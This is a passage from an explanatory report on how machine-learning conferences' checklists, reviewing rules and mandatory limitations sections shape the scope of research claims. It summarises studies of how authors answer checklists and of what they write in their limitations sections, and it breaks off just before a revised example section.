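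The question in item 1 has the same wording today as in NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021). The guidance about generalizing has hardly changed since at least NeurIPS (2022), which had 18 questions in five groups. Other parts have changed more. In 2022, the question about error bars gave the random seed as an example, but authors didn't have to say which variation the bars captured. Justifications were optional, and the guidance on claims included no warning about answering "No". The question about limitations now begins "Does the paper discuss" instead of "Did you describe", so it refers to the paper, which reviewers can check.

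NeurIPS now publishes the final checklist with every accepted paper. This is the most important change for readers because they can compare a "Yes" on item 1 with the abstract, which gives authors a little more reason to answer carefully.

### Ideas that go beyond the tests

In 2026 NeurIPS also began asking authors in its main track to choose a *contribution type*, which affects how reviewers apply the usual criteria. Most papers are "General". "Concept & Feasibility" is for highly original ideas whose scope is too wide for one paper to validate. One example in the announcement (NeurIPS, 2026) is the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design for neural networks. The paper showed promising results on tasks based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and explicitly did not try to explore the design's behavior on other kinds of data. Another example is a 2013 method for fitting Bayesian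 statistical models to large datasets, which could not have been tested on every such model.

For papers of this type, NeurIPS tells reviewers that the ideas may be bigger than one paper can validate but "must be strongly supported nonetheless", through some combination of experiments, analysis and conceptual argument. Authors should choose experiments that indicate the wider importance of the work. The rule resembles the one for COG statements, except that it doesn't require authors to identify which part of a claim rests on theory alone.

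A paper can also be strong with a narrow sample. For "Use-Inspired" papers, which address a particular practical need, NeurIPS expects datasets from outside the common benchmarks, provided they suit the application. In one of its examples, researchers built a system that imitates a global climate model and tested it on "a single, well-chosen dataset". Under the guidance on item 2, they should reflect on using only one dataset, but one may be enough if they claim only to imitate that climate model.

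### The Evaluations and Datasets track

NeurIPS has a separate track for papers whose main contribution is a dataset or a way of testing AI systems. The track was called Datasets and Benchmarks until 2026, when it was renamed Evaluations and Datasets. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems. In their post on the new name, the track chairs of NeurIPS (2026) argue that scientific conclusions often depend as much on what researchers measure, and under which assumptions, as on the model. They add that disagreements between studies frequently come from differences in how researchers designed and reported the tests.

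Authors in this track use the same template as everyone else, but the requirements about scope are more specific. According to the call for papers from NeurIPS (2026), they should explain which claims their contribution supports, under what assumptions, and with what limitations. Under the reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026), reviewers should check that they have done so for new datasets. In the main track, authors assess the scope of their claims themselves under item 1, and reviewers have only general questions about support and limitations.

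Suppose the researchers behind the four-model study submitted their 500 prompts as a dataset. They might write that it supports claims about how often a chat model accepts a false statement in a single message. This would assume that the prompts resemble the mistakes real users make. A limitation would be that nobody should use the scores to compare models' behaviour over long conversations. A reviewer could check each point against how the researchers collected the prompts.

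Besides risking a low score, a paper that omits such an explanation may be out of scope. The track chairs warn that this can happen when a paper presents data without "interpretive boundaries", such as a large data collection with no stated problem or purpose. For a dataset for training models, the *Evaluations & Datasets FAQ* from NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to name the tasks and measures it is meant to improve, state their assumptions and limitations, and demonstrate the improvement. A dataset that only has the "potential" to improve them is out of scope.

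However, enforcement is uneven. The guidelines list mandatory checks for each kind of paper. For datasets, reviewers must confirm that there is a valid description file in Croissant, a machine-readable format, and that it covers biases, limits and intended uses. The list doesn't include checking whether the authors have explained which claims the data support, although this appears twice elsewhere in the guidelines. The specific advice for benchmark papers covers task design and whether another team could rerun the tasks. A general instruction to reflect on the authors' "evaluative claims" applies to every submission, but a hurried reviewer might check the description file without doing this.

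The requirement also differs from a generality statement because it covers what other people may conclude from using a dataset. If the authors also report that four models did badly on it, the track's rules don't require them to say which other models they expect to do badly.

### The ICML and AAAI forms

The 2024 paper guidelines of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) are based on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist and repeat its question about contributions and scope word for word. They leave out the guidance that claims should match how far the results can be expected to generalize, so authors have to work out for themselves what "scope" means. For help with limitations, they refer authors to a 2022 paper by Smith and colleagues.

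An earlier form, ICML's *Paper Best Practices* (2022), is more exact about theorems, stating that readers should be able to easily identify the conditions under which a theorem holds. Scope is simpler for theorems than for experiments, because a theorem applies wherever its assumptions are true, and its authors can list them all.

The ICML (2026) author instructions don't mention a checklist, and scope comes up mainly in the review form. ICML (2026) has reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors have adequately discussed limitations, and advises them to check that empirical claims follow from the empirical results. A diligent reviewer could object to "language models" on that basis, but nothing would have prompted the authors to reconsider the phrase before submitting.

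The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI, has a form that concentrates on reproducibility. The checklist from AAAI (2025) for its January 2026 conference has no question about limitations or about the scope of claims. The nearest items ask whether the paper:

- gives a reason for the choice of datasets;
- separates opinion, hypothesis and speculation from facts and results;
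- states how many runs produced each result;
- reports variation as well as averages.

The first two items would be a good start on a generality statement if authors used them that way. Authors could explain their choice of dataset by naming the wider class of data it represents, and clearly separating results from speculation is close to what Parker wants from two linked statements. But authors can also answer "yes" to the first item if they chose a dataset because it is popular or free. For the February 2027 conference, AAAI made authors upload the checklist separately from the paper, and reviewers' assessment of reproducibility counts towards the decision. The four-model study could get full marks for reproducibility without any change to its abstract.

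## How authors have answered the checklists

Most of the evidence on how authors fill in checklists comes from forms about reproducibility, and very little of it concerns the scope of claims. The evidence shows how seriously authors take such forms and, in a few cases, whether their answers were true.

### Four conferences in natural language processing

The largest study, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four natural language processing (NLP) conferences: EMNLP 2020, NAACL 2021, ACL 2021 and EMNLP 2021. The conferences had received 13,655 submissions, and the study excluded those withdrawn or rejected without review.

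Authors had to complete the form to submit. They marked an item "yes" if the paper contained the information, "no" if it didn't, and "not applicable" if the item made no sense for their work. They didn't have to add anything to the paper. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences didn't publish them. The researchers received the answers without titles or author names, so they couldn't check them against the papers.

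Across all items and conferences, 62.7% of the answers were "yes". Submissions with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. When the researchers grouped submissions by their number of "yes" answers, that number explained 53% of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups. The link is weaker for a single paper or a single item. The overall acceptance rate was 39.4%, and an average "yes" went with a rate only 0.9 percentage points higher. The link also doesn't show that ticking "yes" helps, since careful authors probably report more details and also write better papers.

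### Papers that answered "yes" to everything

The pattern did not hold for the 664 submissions, about 6% of the total, whose authors answered "yes" to every item. These submissions had a below-average acceptance rate at all four conferences, with the gap ranging from 3.3 percentage points (NAACL 2021) to 9.9 (EMNLP 2020). Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors hadn't read the items. The form was mandatory, and giving the same answer throughout was about as close as an author could get to skipping it. The researchers also take the low acceptance rate as a sign that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklists.

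NAACL 2021, which let authors leave items blank, provides some support for this explanation. The 89 submissions that left every item blank had an acceptance rate 24.1 points below average. NAACL also had the smallest drop in acceptance rate for all-"yes" papers, as one would expect if careless authors left the checklist blank instead of answering "yes" to everything.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the researchers say they cannot know how many all-"yes" forms were careless. The checklist included an attention check, an item on whether the paper clearly describes its model or algorithm. Almost every author should answer "yes" to this item, so it can identify people who tick "no" throughout but not people who tick "yes" throughout.

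Part of the drop may also have a more innocent explanation. Authors who truthfully answered "yes" to everything must have collected new data, since one item was about how they collected it. Submissions with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 points lower than the others, and the rate was below average even when authors described the collection.

### What the 19 items covered

The checklists contained 19 different items, 16 of which appeared at all four conferences. Almost none of them concerned scope.

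| Subject | Items | What the information tells readers about scope |
|---|---|---|
| Method and code | A clear description of the model or algorithm; a link to the code | Nothing |
| Computing | Hardware; running time; number of parameters | Only the size of the tested models |
| Tuning | Range of each setting; best settings; number of settings tried; method of choosing them | Nothing |
| Results | Scores on the data used for tuning; definitions of the measures; number of training and evaluation runs; summary statistics such as error bars | How much the result varied within the experiment |
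| Data | Size and other statistics; split into training and test sets; exclusions and processing; a download link; how the authors collected new data; languages | Which data the authors tested, and in which languages |

Of the checklist items, naming the languages studied comes closest to a generality statement. Only NAACL 2021 had a separate item for this, although EMNLP 2021 mentioned languages in its item on data statistics. According to Magnusson and colleagues, the NAACL item was included because researchers should acknowledge which communities of speakers a technology serves.

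However, naming a language describes the tested sample, and authors could do so without discussing any other language. Suppose a team builds a program that summarises text and tests it on English news articles. If the team names English, it can answer "yes" and still write in the abstract that the program "summarises text". A reader who notices the word "English" can see that the claim is broader than the test, but the form gives the team no reason to narrow it. The 62.7% therefore measures how often authors said they had reported technical details, and provides almost no information about whether they had limited their claims.

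### Whether a "yes" about code was true

The best-known check on whether authors answer truthfully comes from the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme, which Pineau and colleagues ran and described. The programme consisted of the reproducibility checklist, a code-sharing policy, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. NeurIPS expected but didn't require code for accepted papers with new algorithms, and authors had until the final version to provide it.

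Authors said on the checklist that they had included code with 38.8% of submissions. When Pineau and colleagues counted only submissions for which at least one reviewer reported seeing code, the share fell to 27.7%, so reviewers confirmed 71.5% of the claims. If the same proportion held for the NLP conferences, where 45.9% of authors said they had linked to code, the real share there would be about 33%.

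The other 28.5% of claims weren't necessarily false. A reviewer can overlook a link, and some authors may have counted a promise to release code later. Magnusson and colleagues found comments from NLP authors who had done this. A confirmed claim also doesn't prove that the code worked. Reviewers had looked at the code in only 2,255 of the 5,298 cases where they reported that a paper came with it.

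In 2019, authors marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions had theory as their main subject. These answers are hard to believe, because many of the non-theory papers among them must have included experiments whose results could have varied. Pineau and colleagues call the answers surprising, and they list the general accuracy of checklist answers among the questions their programme left open.

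All these figures cover habits from 2019 to 2021, when the forms were new. Even within the 2019 programme, the share of papers with code rose to 74.4% by the final version.

### Later measurements

Magnusson and colleagues recommended that conferences make the answers public so that authors would be more accountable. EMNLP did so in 2025 for all accepted papers. By then the NLP conferences had moved to the Responsible NLP Checklist, which covers ethics as well as reproducibility. Authors cite a section of the paper when they answer "yes" and give an explanation when they answer "no". *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 of the EMNLP 2025 papers.

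Jinnath and Zhao found that 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were poor, meaning very short or empty. In 6% of the checklists, authors contradicted themselves. For example, an author might state that a study had no human participants and then answer "yes" to an item about recruiting them. Length is a crude test of an explanation, since "We used only public data" may be enough for some items. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness because the two answers can't both be true.

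Two items on this form are more relevant to scope than most of the older ones. One is about whether the paper describes its limitations, and the other is about whether authors have documented the coverage of their data, such as its subject areas, languages and demographic groups. But a "yes" on limitations means little at EMNLP, which rejects papers without a limitations section, and the coverage item concerns the data, not the conclusions that authors draw from them. The 44.9% figure doesn't help either, because it applies only to "no" answers. Jinnath and Zhao have released data that link each answer to the section it cites, so other researchers could check whether those sections contain what the authors promised.

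One conference has also checked papers by running their code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of 36 papers accepted at STAI-X 2026. For each table or figure with experimental results, authors stated which command would reproduce it, what the output should be, and how closely it should match the paper. An AI agent then examined the code and ran it where possible, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise.

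The audit covered 133 tables and figures and led to 20 complaints about ten papers, for code that was missing, didn't run or didn't match the paper. The authors responded to all 20, and reviewers closed them, although in some cases nobody had confirmed a full reproduction. Checks failed for 85 of the 133 results, but the agent judged that 68 of these failures required nothing from the authors. A check can fail for acceptable reasons, such as private data or an experiment that takes too long to repeat, so someone has to interpret the result even when the check is of code. STAI-X authors had more reason to cooperate than most, because the conference wouldn't publish a paper with unresolved problems.

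### Five answers to the NeurIPS questions on claims and limitations

Nobody appears to have carried out a census of the answers to items 1 and 2 of the NeurIPS checklist, on claims and limitations. NeurIPS has published completed checklists with its papers, so the material for one exists. Until somebody does the work, individual checklists can show what authors write but not how common each kind of answer is. The five papers below are illustrations and not a representative sample:

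- Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models*, improve a type of model that can generate an image in a single step.
- Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, compare ten methods for predicting how long it will take until an event such as a death.
- Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, test how well language models fill in sentences missing from a story.
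- Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, present an algorithm that finds the few features on which a classifier's decisions mostly depend.
- Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, calculate guaranteed upper limits on the error rates of models that check other models' answers for safety.

All five teams answered "yes" to both items. To justify an answer, a team could point to a section, restate the question as a claim, or state the scope of a result by naming the cases it does or doesn't cover.

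| Paper | Item 1, claims | Item 2, limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Restatement, with a pointer to the introduction | Pointer |
| Dening and colleagues | Pointer | Pointer |
| Hossain and colleagues | Restatement, with a mention of the experiments | Pointer |
| Koriche and Bounia | Restatement | Pointer, with a list of topics that includes "scope" |
| Lamb and colleagues | Restatement, with a pointer to the introduction and experiments | Pointer, with a list of topics that includes "scope" |

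None of the ten justifications states a scope. The closest are the item 2 answers from Koriche and Bounia and from Lamb and colleagues, who mention that a later section discusses scope but don't say what the scope is.

It is understandable that authors answer with pointers. In 2024, NeurIPS tried out a language model that commented on authors' draft answers, and *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces its instructions. Under these instructions, the justification for a "yes" should point to the relevant section and "is not expected to contain anything else". A pointer helps only if it leads to the right place, and Nguyen and colleagues support their answer on the accuracy of the abstract and introduction by referring to the introduction itself. Restating the checklist question is even less useful. Koriche and Bounia write that their abstract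 and introduction "clearly articulate" the contributions, which doesn't show whether the claims are too broad.

A paper can justify its checklist answers weakly and still be careful about scope. The abstract by Koriche and Bounia precisely limits the analysis to inputs whose features are discrete and independent. Dening and colleagues gave the shortest answers of the five, including "see Conclusion 5", but their whole paper is about how far comparisons between methods carry over from one kind of dataset to another. They chose 49 datasets with 26 to 100,000 observations and found that the ranking of methods changes with dataset size and the number of features.

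The most explicit statement of scope is in the paper by Lamb and colleagues, in a paragraph headed "Assumptions and scope". Their guarantee holds only if the cases used to calculate it come from the same source as the cases the safety checker will later see. The monitored model, its settings and the mix of prompts must also stay the same, and the guarantee must be recalculated if any of them changes in a way that affects the cases. This paragraph is in Section 4, but the answer to checklist item 2 cites Section 6. The answer could have been "Yes. The guarantee lapses if the monitored model or the mix of prompts changes (Section 4)", which is no longer than a typical justification.

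Hossain and colleagues tested 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, as their abstract states. But the abstract ends with a finding about what makes the task difficult for "current LLMs", which also include closed commercial models. The team tested none of these, and neither justification includes a reason for extending the finding to them.

In the same checklist, Hossain and colleagues answered "no" to item 7, on error bars, partly because their settings made the models' output "deterministic or near-deterministic". But they ran the models at a temperature of 0.8, according to Section 3.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0.8 the same prompt will often produce different text. They may have been thinking of the separate model that graded the answers, which they ran at a temperature of 0. Readers can easily find the mistake because the checklist answer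 and Section 3.2 are about the same recorded setting.

### Why a "yes" about scope is harder to verify

A claim about code can be checked by running the code. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper that reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models. Its authors declare that their script will reproduce both numbers to within 0.001, but the script prints 0.64 and 0.36. Anyone who runs it will see the mismatch and may guess the cause, since the printed numbers are the squares of the published ones.

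Authors can also answer "yes" loosely when asked about code. Nguyen and colleagues answered "yes" to the NeurIPS question on open access to code and explained that they would release it upon acceptance. But a reader can see immediately that the code isn't available yet, and can check again later.

A "yes" to item 1 is harder to test, for several reasons:

- **The claim may be vague.** Before reviewers can compare "current LLMs" with the tested sample, they have to decide which models the phrase covers, and they may disagree.
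- **There is no agreed tolerance.** A script's output either falls within 0.001 of the published number or it doesn't. No rule specifies how many model families researchers must test before they can write "chat models".
- **The evidence may not exist yet.** A claim may cover models that nobody has tested, including some that will only come out after the paper does.
- **One answer covers two questions.** Item 1 is about contributions and scope together. Authors who have described their contributions correctly may answer "yes" without thinking about scope. None of the five justifications for item 1 mentions how far the results extend.

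Without running any tests, reviewers can still show that some "yes" answers are wrong. For example, the abstract of the four-model study makes an unsupported claim about "language models". If authors do give a reason for generalising, reviewers can only judge how plausible it is.

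## Writing a mandatory limitations section

The main conferences in natural language processing require authors to write a limitations section as well as answer a checklist question about limitations. The section has no length limit, so it is an obvious place to explain how far a result extends. Most authors use it to list what they didn't test, and far fewer say where they expect the result to hold.

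### What the ACL venues require

ACL Rolling Review now requires a limitations section in all long and short papers, a rule that EMNLP introduced in 2022. The section goes at the end of the paper, before the references, and doesn't count towards the page limit.

Authors may not introduce new methods, analysis or results in the section, and ACL Rolling Review may desk-reject papers that do. This rule stops people from using the section as extra space for an eight-page paper, but it also affects how they can write about scope. If the four-model study added a test of a fifth model, that test would have to go in the main text. The study's argument about human approval ratings probably belongs there too. It explains where the result should hold, which isn't a limitation, and a strict chair could call it new analysis.

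Authors also complete the Responsible NLP checklist. Item A1 is "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" In its guidance, ACL Rolling Review tells authors to reflect on the scope of their claims, for example if they tested an approach on only a few datasets or languages, or did only a few runs. Apart from the mention of languages, this is close to item 2 on the NeurIPS checklist. Authors should also point out strong assumptions and consider what would happen if these were false. If they study bias in models, they should state which definition of bias they use.

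The same guidance could mislead authors, because it tells them that they could discuss limitations in the conclusion. The submission rules require rejection of any paper without a separate limitations section, even if its conclusion discusses limitations.

In *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, NAACL 2022 asked authors only to point to sections of their paper, so any detail about scope has to be in the paper. Since December 2024, ACL Rolling Review has treated a badly completed checklist, such as one where authors answer "yes" to everything or leave out section numbers, as possible grounds for desk rejection. Authors can avoid this penalty by citing the right section, even if that section is uninformative.

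### A procedure for finding limitations

Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) offer more practical help in *REAL ML*. Their tool, which ICML has recommended to authors, is a set of guided activities with a worksheet. They define limitations as drawbacks in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. They treat possible harm to society as a separate subject and advise authors to discuss it elsewhere.

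Authors work through four activities, alone or as a team:

1. Look for sources of limitations (about 15 minutes). Authors note constraints they couldn't avoid, such as a lack of time or money, and problems they didn't foresee, such as failed experiments. They also review their own decisions, using a list of nine points where researchers make choices, from the make-up of the team to the datasets and metrics.
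2. Recognise limitations (about 30 minutes). They list every limitation they can think of and record its type and source.
3. Explore each one (about 10 minutes per limitation). They write down what they could have done instead, with the pros and cons. They then consider what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and people affected by the technology need to know.
4. Draft the section (about 25 minutes). If space is short, they concentrate on the limitations that most affect the validity of the findings. Where they are unsure of an effect, they report what they know first and label the rest as speculation.

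Smith and colleagues list seven types of limitation: fidelity to the real problem, generalizability, robustness, reproducibility, resource requirements, tensions between values, and vulnerability to mistakes and misuse. The scope of claims comes under generalizability, where authors consider how far the results hold in other contexts and how broadly readers should interpret the claims.

The first prototype listed "scope of claims" as a separate type, with examples such as using a single dataset or a single random seed. Merging it with generalizability shortened the list but blurred the difference between a result that may not hold elsewhere and a claim that is worded too broadly.

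In one of the worksheet's examples, a team hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to label social media comments as toxic or not. The team could have recruited users of the social media platform or given the workers more detailed instructions. It should therefore tell readers that its claims are specific to the hired workers' views of toxicity and may not extend to other people's.

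The authors of the four-model study could fill in a row like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limitation | We tested four chat models from only two families. |
| Type | Generalizability |
| Source | Our decision, because we wanted to compare models from the same developer. |
| Alternatives | Four models from four families would have told us more about chat models in general, but we couldn't have compared models within a family. |
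| What people should know | Models from other developers may behave differently, so our average is not an estimate for all chat models. |

The worksheet has no column for cases where authors still expect the result to hold. Anyone who wants to use the worksheet to describe scope could add one. In this example, the entry might be "other chat models trained on human approval ratings, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them".

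### How Smith and colleagues developed and tested the tool

Thirty researchers took part. In the first stage, 20 machine learning researchers, chosen from 100 volunteers, each used the current version of the tool on a paper they had already written. Smith and colleagues watched, asked for feedback and revised the tool as they went. Six experts in neighbouring fields, such as psychology and research ethics, then commented on it. In the last stage, four more machine learning researchers used a nearly final version by themselves on papers they hadn't yet submitted.

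The order of the activities is based on these trials. When participants saw the types of limitation first, they stuck too closely to the examples. They came up with more limitations when they first considered why they had made each decision.

The interview participants also disagreed about untested cases. One wanted authors to make their "I don't knows" explicit. Another compared speculative caveats to health warnings that people repeat for decades although nobody has tested them. A warning that a result "may not generalize" can do similar damage if it discourages people from using a method that would work for them. If authors give a reason for the warning, readers can judge whether it applies to their case.

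There is little evidence that the tool improves papers. All four participants in the last stage agreed or strongly agreed that they felt better prepared to write about the limitations of their work. But they came from the developers' institutions or were close collaborators, and nobody compared their limitations sections with ones written without the tool. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a larger evaluation is needed.

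Several participants would have liked something similar earlier in their research, when they could still have changed the design. The ban on new results in the limitations section is another reason to start early. If authors discover a week before the deadline that they need a third model family, they may only have time to report its absence as a limitation.

### A study of 16,067 limitations sections

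In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) analysed the limitations sections of 16,067 ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025. They used qualitative coding, in which researchers attach short labels, called codes, to passages of text and count the codes.

One language model split each section into sentences or clauses. A second, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled these using a codebook (a list of codes with definitions and examples) and could propose new codes. The work took four rounds, one for 2020 to 2022 and one for each later year. After each round, the researchers decided which proposed codes to accept. The codebook grew from 18 types of limitation to 40, and by the end it also had 10 codes for other material, such as plans for future work.

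To check the model's labels, two or three of the researchers independently labelled each of 150 sections. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.644, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. This is slightly below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, so the task was hard for people too. The researchers then settled their differences and compared the model's labels with the agreed ones. About 83% of the model's labels were correct, and it found about 81% of the agreed labels, for a combined F1 score of 0.801.

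The model's labels matched the agreed labels more closely for "Scope Limitation", the most common type of limitation (alpha = 0.717), than for "Methodological Constraints", the next most common (alpha = 0.494). The figures on scope are therefore more reliable than those on methods, but they are still approximate.

### How many papers have the section

Fewer than 10% of papers had a dedicated limitations section before conferences began to require one. The share rose to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, the first conference with the requirement, then to 98.9% at ACL 2023 and 100% at EMNLP 2025.

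Despite the threat of automatic rejection, 30 of the 1,376 papers that EMNLP accepted in 2022 had no limitations section. Thaeprasit and colleagues found 95 such papers across the seven conferences from EMNLP 2022 to EMNLP 2025. Fifty of them discussed limitations elsewhere, and the other 45 had no passage on limitations. Organisers evidently needed a few years to enforce the rule, although they could check it by looking for a heading.

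### What authors write about scope

In 2020, about 30% of the sections contained a scope limitation, which the codebook defines as a deliberate boundary of the study, such as an omitted language or model size. By 2025 the share was over 65%. The researchers also divided scope limitations by subject. The table gives the number of sections for 2020 and 2021, when there were only about 165 in total, and the percentage of sections for later years.

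| What the authors restricted | 2020 and 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size or family of models | 3 sections | 11.0% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| Tasks | 14 sections | 13.2% | 14.5% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Languages | 6 sections | 13.1% | 14.6% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| Datasets | 15 sections | 10.3% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| Way of testing, such as prompting only | 11 sections | 4.5% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
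| Subject area | 2 sections | 5.7% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| Text only, without images or sound | 0 sections | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Remarks about models grew fastest. Authors typically state that they tested models up to a certain size and that their findings may not generalize to larger ones. Thaeprasit and colleagues link the growth to the arrival of large language models. Researchers who test only a few of the many available models have an obvious omission to report. This was less common when researchers mostly built and tested their own models.

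Only 2.3% of all the limitations sections contain a warning that a model or dataset may become outdated, which is surprisingly low for a field where many studies use commercial models that change or disappear.

Papers whose authors all worked for very large companies mentioned scope limitations less often (56.6%) than papers with no authors from such companies (63.6%). The companies may have the money to test more models and languages, and so have fewer limitations to report, or their researchers may be less forthcoming. The study covers what authors report, not what they left out, so it can't separate these explanations.

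The codebook also helps to show how many authors go beyond describing their tested sample. Three of the codes are relevant:

| Code | Share of sections | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope Limitation | 62.9% | What the authors excluded from the study |
| Generalization Gap | 15.0% | Failure, or doubt about success, in other languages, models, tasks or settings |
| Theoretical Projection | 16.2% | Guesses or open uncertainty about untested cases |

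The code "Theoretical Projection" comes closest to stating a target population. One example is a team that expects its method to do better on another kind of classification task but hasn't confirmed it. Only about one section in six has this code, which also includes guesses without a reason and plain statements of uncertainty, so the share of sections with a justified target population is probably much lower. Some authors may put one in their discussion, which the study didn't cover. The human check didn't cover this code or "Generalization Gap", because it used the original list of codes and the researchers added both after the first round.

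### Length and order

Since the mandate, the median section at each conference has been 138 to 150 words long. The average number of limitation types per section rose from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025. The median section at EMNLP 2025 had 139 words, or about 46 per limitation type, including any excuses and future plans. The sample COG statements in psychology have up to twice as many words for scope alone.

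Part of the rise in types may come from the coding. The average number of types rose from about 2.5 in 2022 to 2.9 in 2023, just after the codebook had expanded from 18 types to 37. With a longer list, the model could divide the same text into more types. The effect may be small, because the researchers added new codes to the earlier sections when the model proposed them.

Three quarters of the sections mention future work. When authors follow a limitation with something other than another limitation, it is future work in 40.2% of cases, compared with 32.8% when the researchers randomly shuffled the order of the codes within each section. Justifications, such as a lack of suitable data, are the second most common at 19.7%. Thaeprasit and colleagues call this pattern a "soft landing" because it may make the limitation seem less serious.

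Authors also tend to mention good results just before admitting that their method did worse than others. A statement of strong performance comes immediately before 23.3% of these admissions, compared with 9.1% in the shuffled sections. The order alone doesn't prove that authors want to distract readers, since a sentence such as "Our method is more accurate but takes twice as long" has the same order and is clear.

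The researchers found that 90 limitations sections in 2025, or 1.4% of that year's total, stated no limitation, though all of the papers met the formal requirement. In some of these sections, the limitation appeared only as a suggestion for future research.

### Whether the mandate changed what authors write

The mandate almost certainly explains why nearly every paper now has a limitations section, because no other cause would have worked so suddenly.

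It is much less clear why scope limitations became more common within the sections. Remarks on scope overtook remarks on methodological constraints at almost exactly the time of EMNLP 2022, which makes the mandate look responsible. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against this conclusion, and there are several other possible causes:

- **Different authors.** The sections from 2020 and 2021 came from the few people who chose to write one. Those from 2023 came from almost everyone. Volunteers may have had an unusual methodological problem to discuss, while authors who had to write something may have picked the easiest limitation to name, which is usually a model or dataset they didn't test.
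- **Different research.** Large language models spread through the field in the same years. Remarks about models kept increasing until 2024, when nearly every paper already had a section, so the mandate can't be the whole explanation.
- **The checklist.** ACL Rolling Review, in *Arr Changes December*, made the Responsible NLP checklist compulsory for its submissions from December 2021, about half a year before the EMNLP 2022 deadline. Item A1 may have prompted authors to think about datasets and languages even without a mandatory section.
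- **Different codes.** The codebook changed most after the 2020 to 2022 round, so the researchers' measuring tool changed at nearly the same time as the rule.

Researchers could learn more by applying the same codes to papers from a conference that didn't introduce a mandate, such as NeurIPS, which encourages but doesn't require a separate limitations section. If scope limitations became just as common there, the change in research would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also compare papers by the same teams before and after the mandate, which would reduce the effect of differences between authors.

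### From a tested sample to a prediction

The organisers of the 2023 conferences realised that authors might simply list what they had tested. ACL warned that just saying the results are for English only was probably not what it expected. It preferred a statement that the method works mostly for languages with limited morphology, like English. EACL 2023 put the same advice in its paper template.

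Morphology is the way words change form. English nouns have only a few forms, Vietnamese words don't change at all, and a Finnish noun can have dozens of forms. Readers can predict from the sentence ACL prefers, but not from "English only", that the method should work in Vietnamese and may struggle in Finnish.

However, the preferred sentence is also a larger claim. A team that has tested only English has no evidence that its method works in Vietnamese, and the advice doesn't include a reminder to say so. A safer version would be: "We tested only English. Our method treats each form of a word as a separate word, so we expect it to do worse in languages such as Finnish." This states the tested sample, the prediction and the reason separately.

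The same applies to studies of models. The authors of the four-model study could write any of these sentences:

| Sentence | What readers learn | Later finding that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| We tested only four chat models from two families. | The tested sample | None |
| Our findings may not generalize to other models. | Almost nothing, since this is true of most studies | None |
| We expect the same result in other chat models trained on human approval ratings, which we did not test. | A target population | Several such models that usually correct their users |

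The first sentence is still needed, because readers can't judge the prediction in the third without knowing what the authors tested. The second sentence could be left out.

### Common failures and how to spot them

**Future work in place of a limitation.** The authors write that "extending the analysis to more model families is an interesting direction", but never state that they tested only two. The sentence describes a study that hasn't been done yet. To find this problem, authors can delete every sentence about future research and check whether the limitation is still stated. If it isn't, they should add a sentence about what they did and how it affects the claim.

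The caveat "Due to limited resources, we could not test all models" is generic because it would fit thousands of papers. Authors can test a caveat by imagining it in a paper on a different subject. If it still makes sense there, it needs a detail from their own study, such as which models they left out and why those might behave differently. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that limitations vary little between research areas, with only 32 of 1,160 combinations of area and limitation type differing significantly from the average. Generic caveats could explain this, but researchers in different areas also use similar models and datasets, and rare limitations would need very large differences to reach statistical significance.

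**Limits that contradict the abstract.** In the four-model study, the abstract is about "language models", but the limitations section is about "four chat models from two families". The mismatch is easy to miss when each is read alone, so authors should compare the nouns in the two sections. If the abstract's noun is broader, they need to narrow it or give a reason for extending the claim beyond what they tested. Thaeprasit and colleagues couldn't count such mismatches because they read only the limitations sections, but the review of medical articles mentioned earlier suggests that these mismatches may be common.

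Tone can be a problem too. Smith and colleagues cite Lorelei Lingard and Christopher Watling, who write about academic writing in health research and distinguish three styles of describing limitations. In the confessional style, authors beg reviewers to forgive their work's flaws. In the dismissal, they mention a limitation only to say it doesn't matter. In the reflection, which Smith and colleagues consider ideal, they explain how uncertainty and assumptions affect their findings. An apology for testing only two families doesn't help readers judge whether a third would behave the same way.

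### A revised section for the four-model study

A weak section for the study might read:

> Due to limited resources, we tested only four chat models. Our findings may not generalize to other models. We leave a larger study to future work.

The authors could replace it with this one, assuming that all their prompts were in English and opened with the same phrase:

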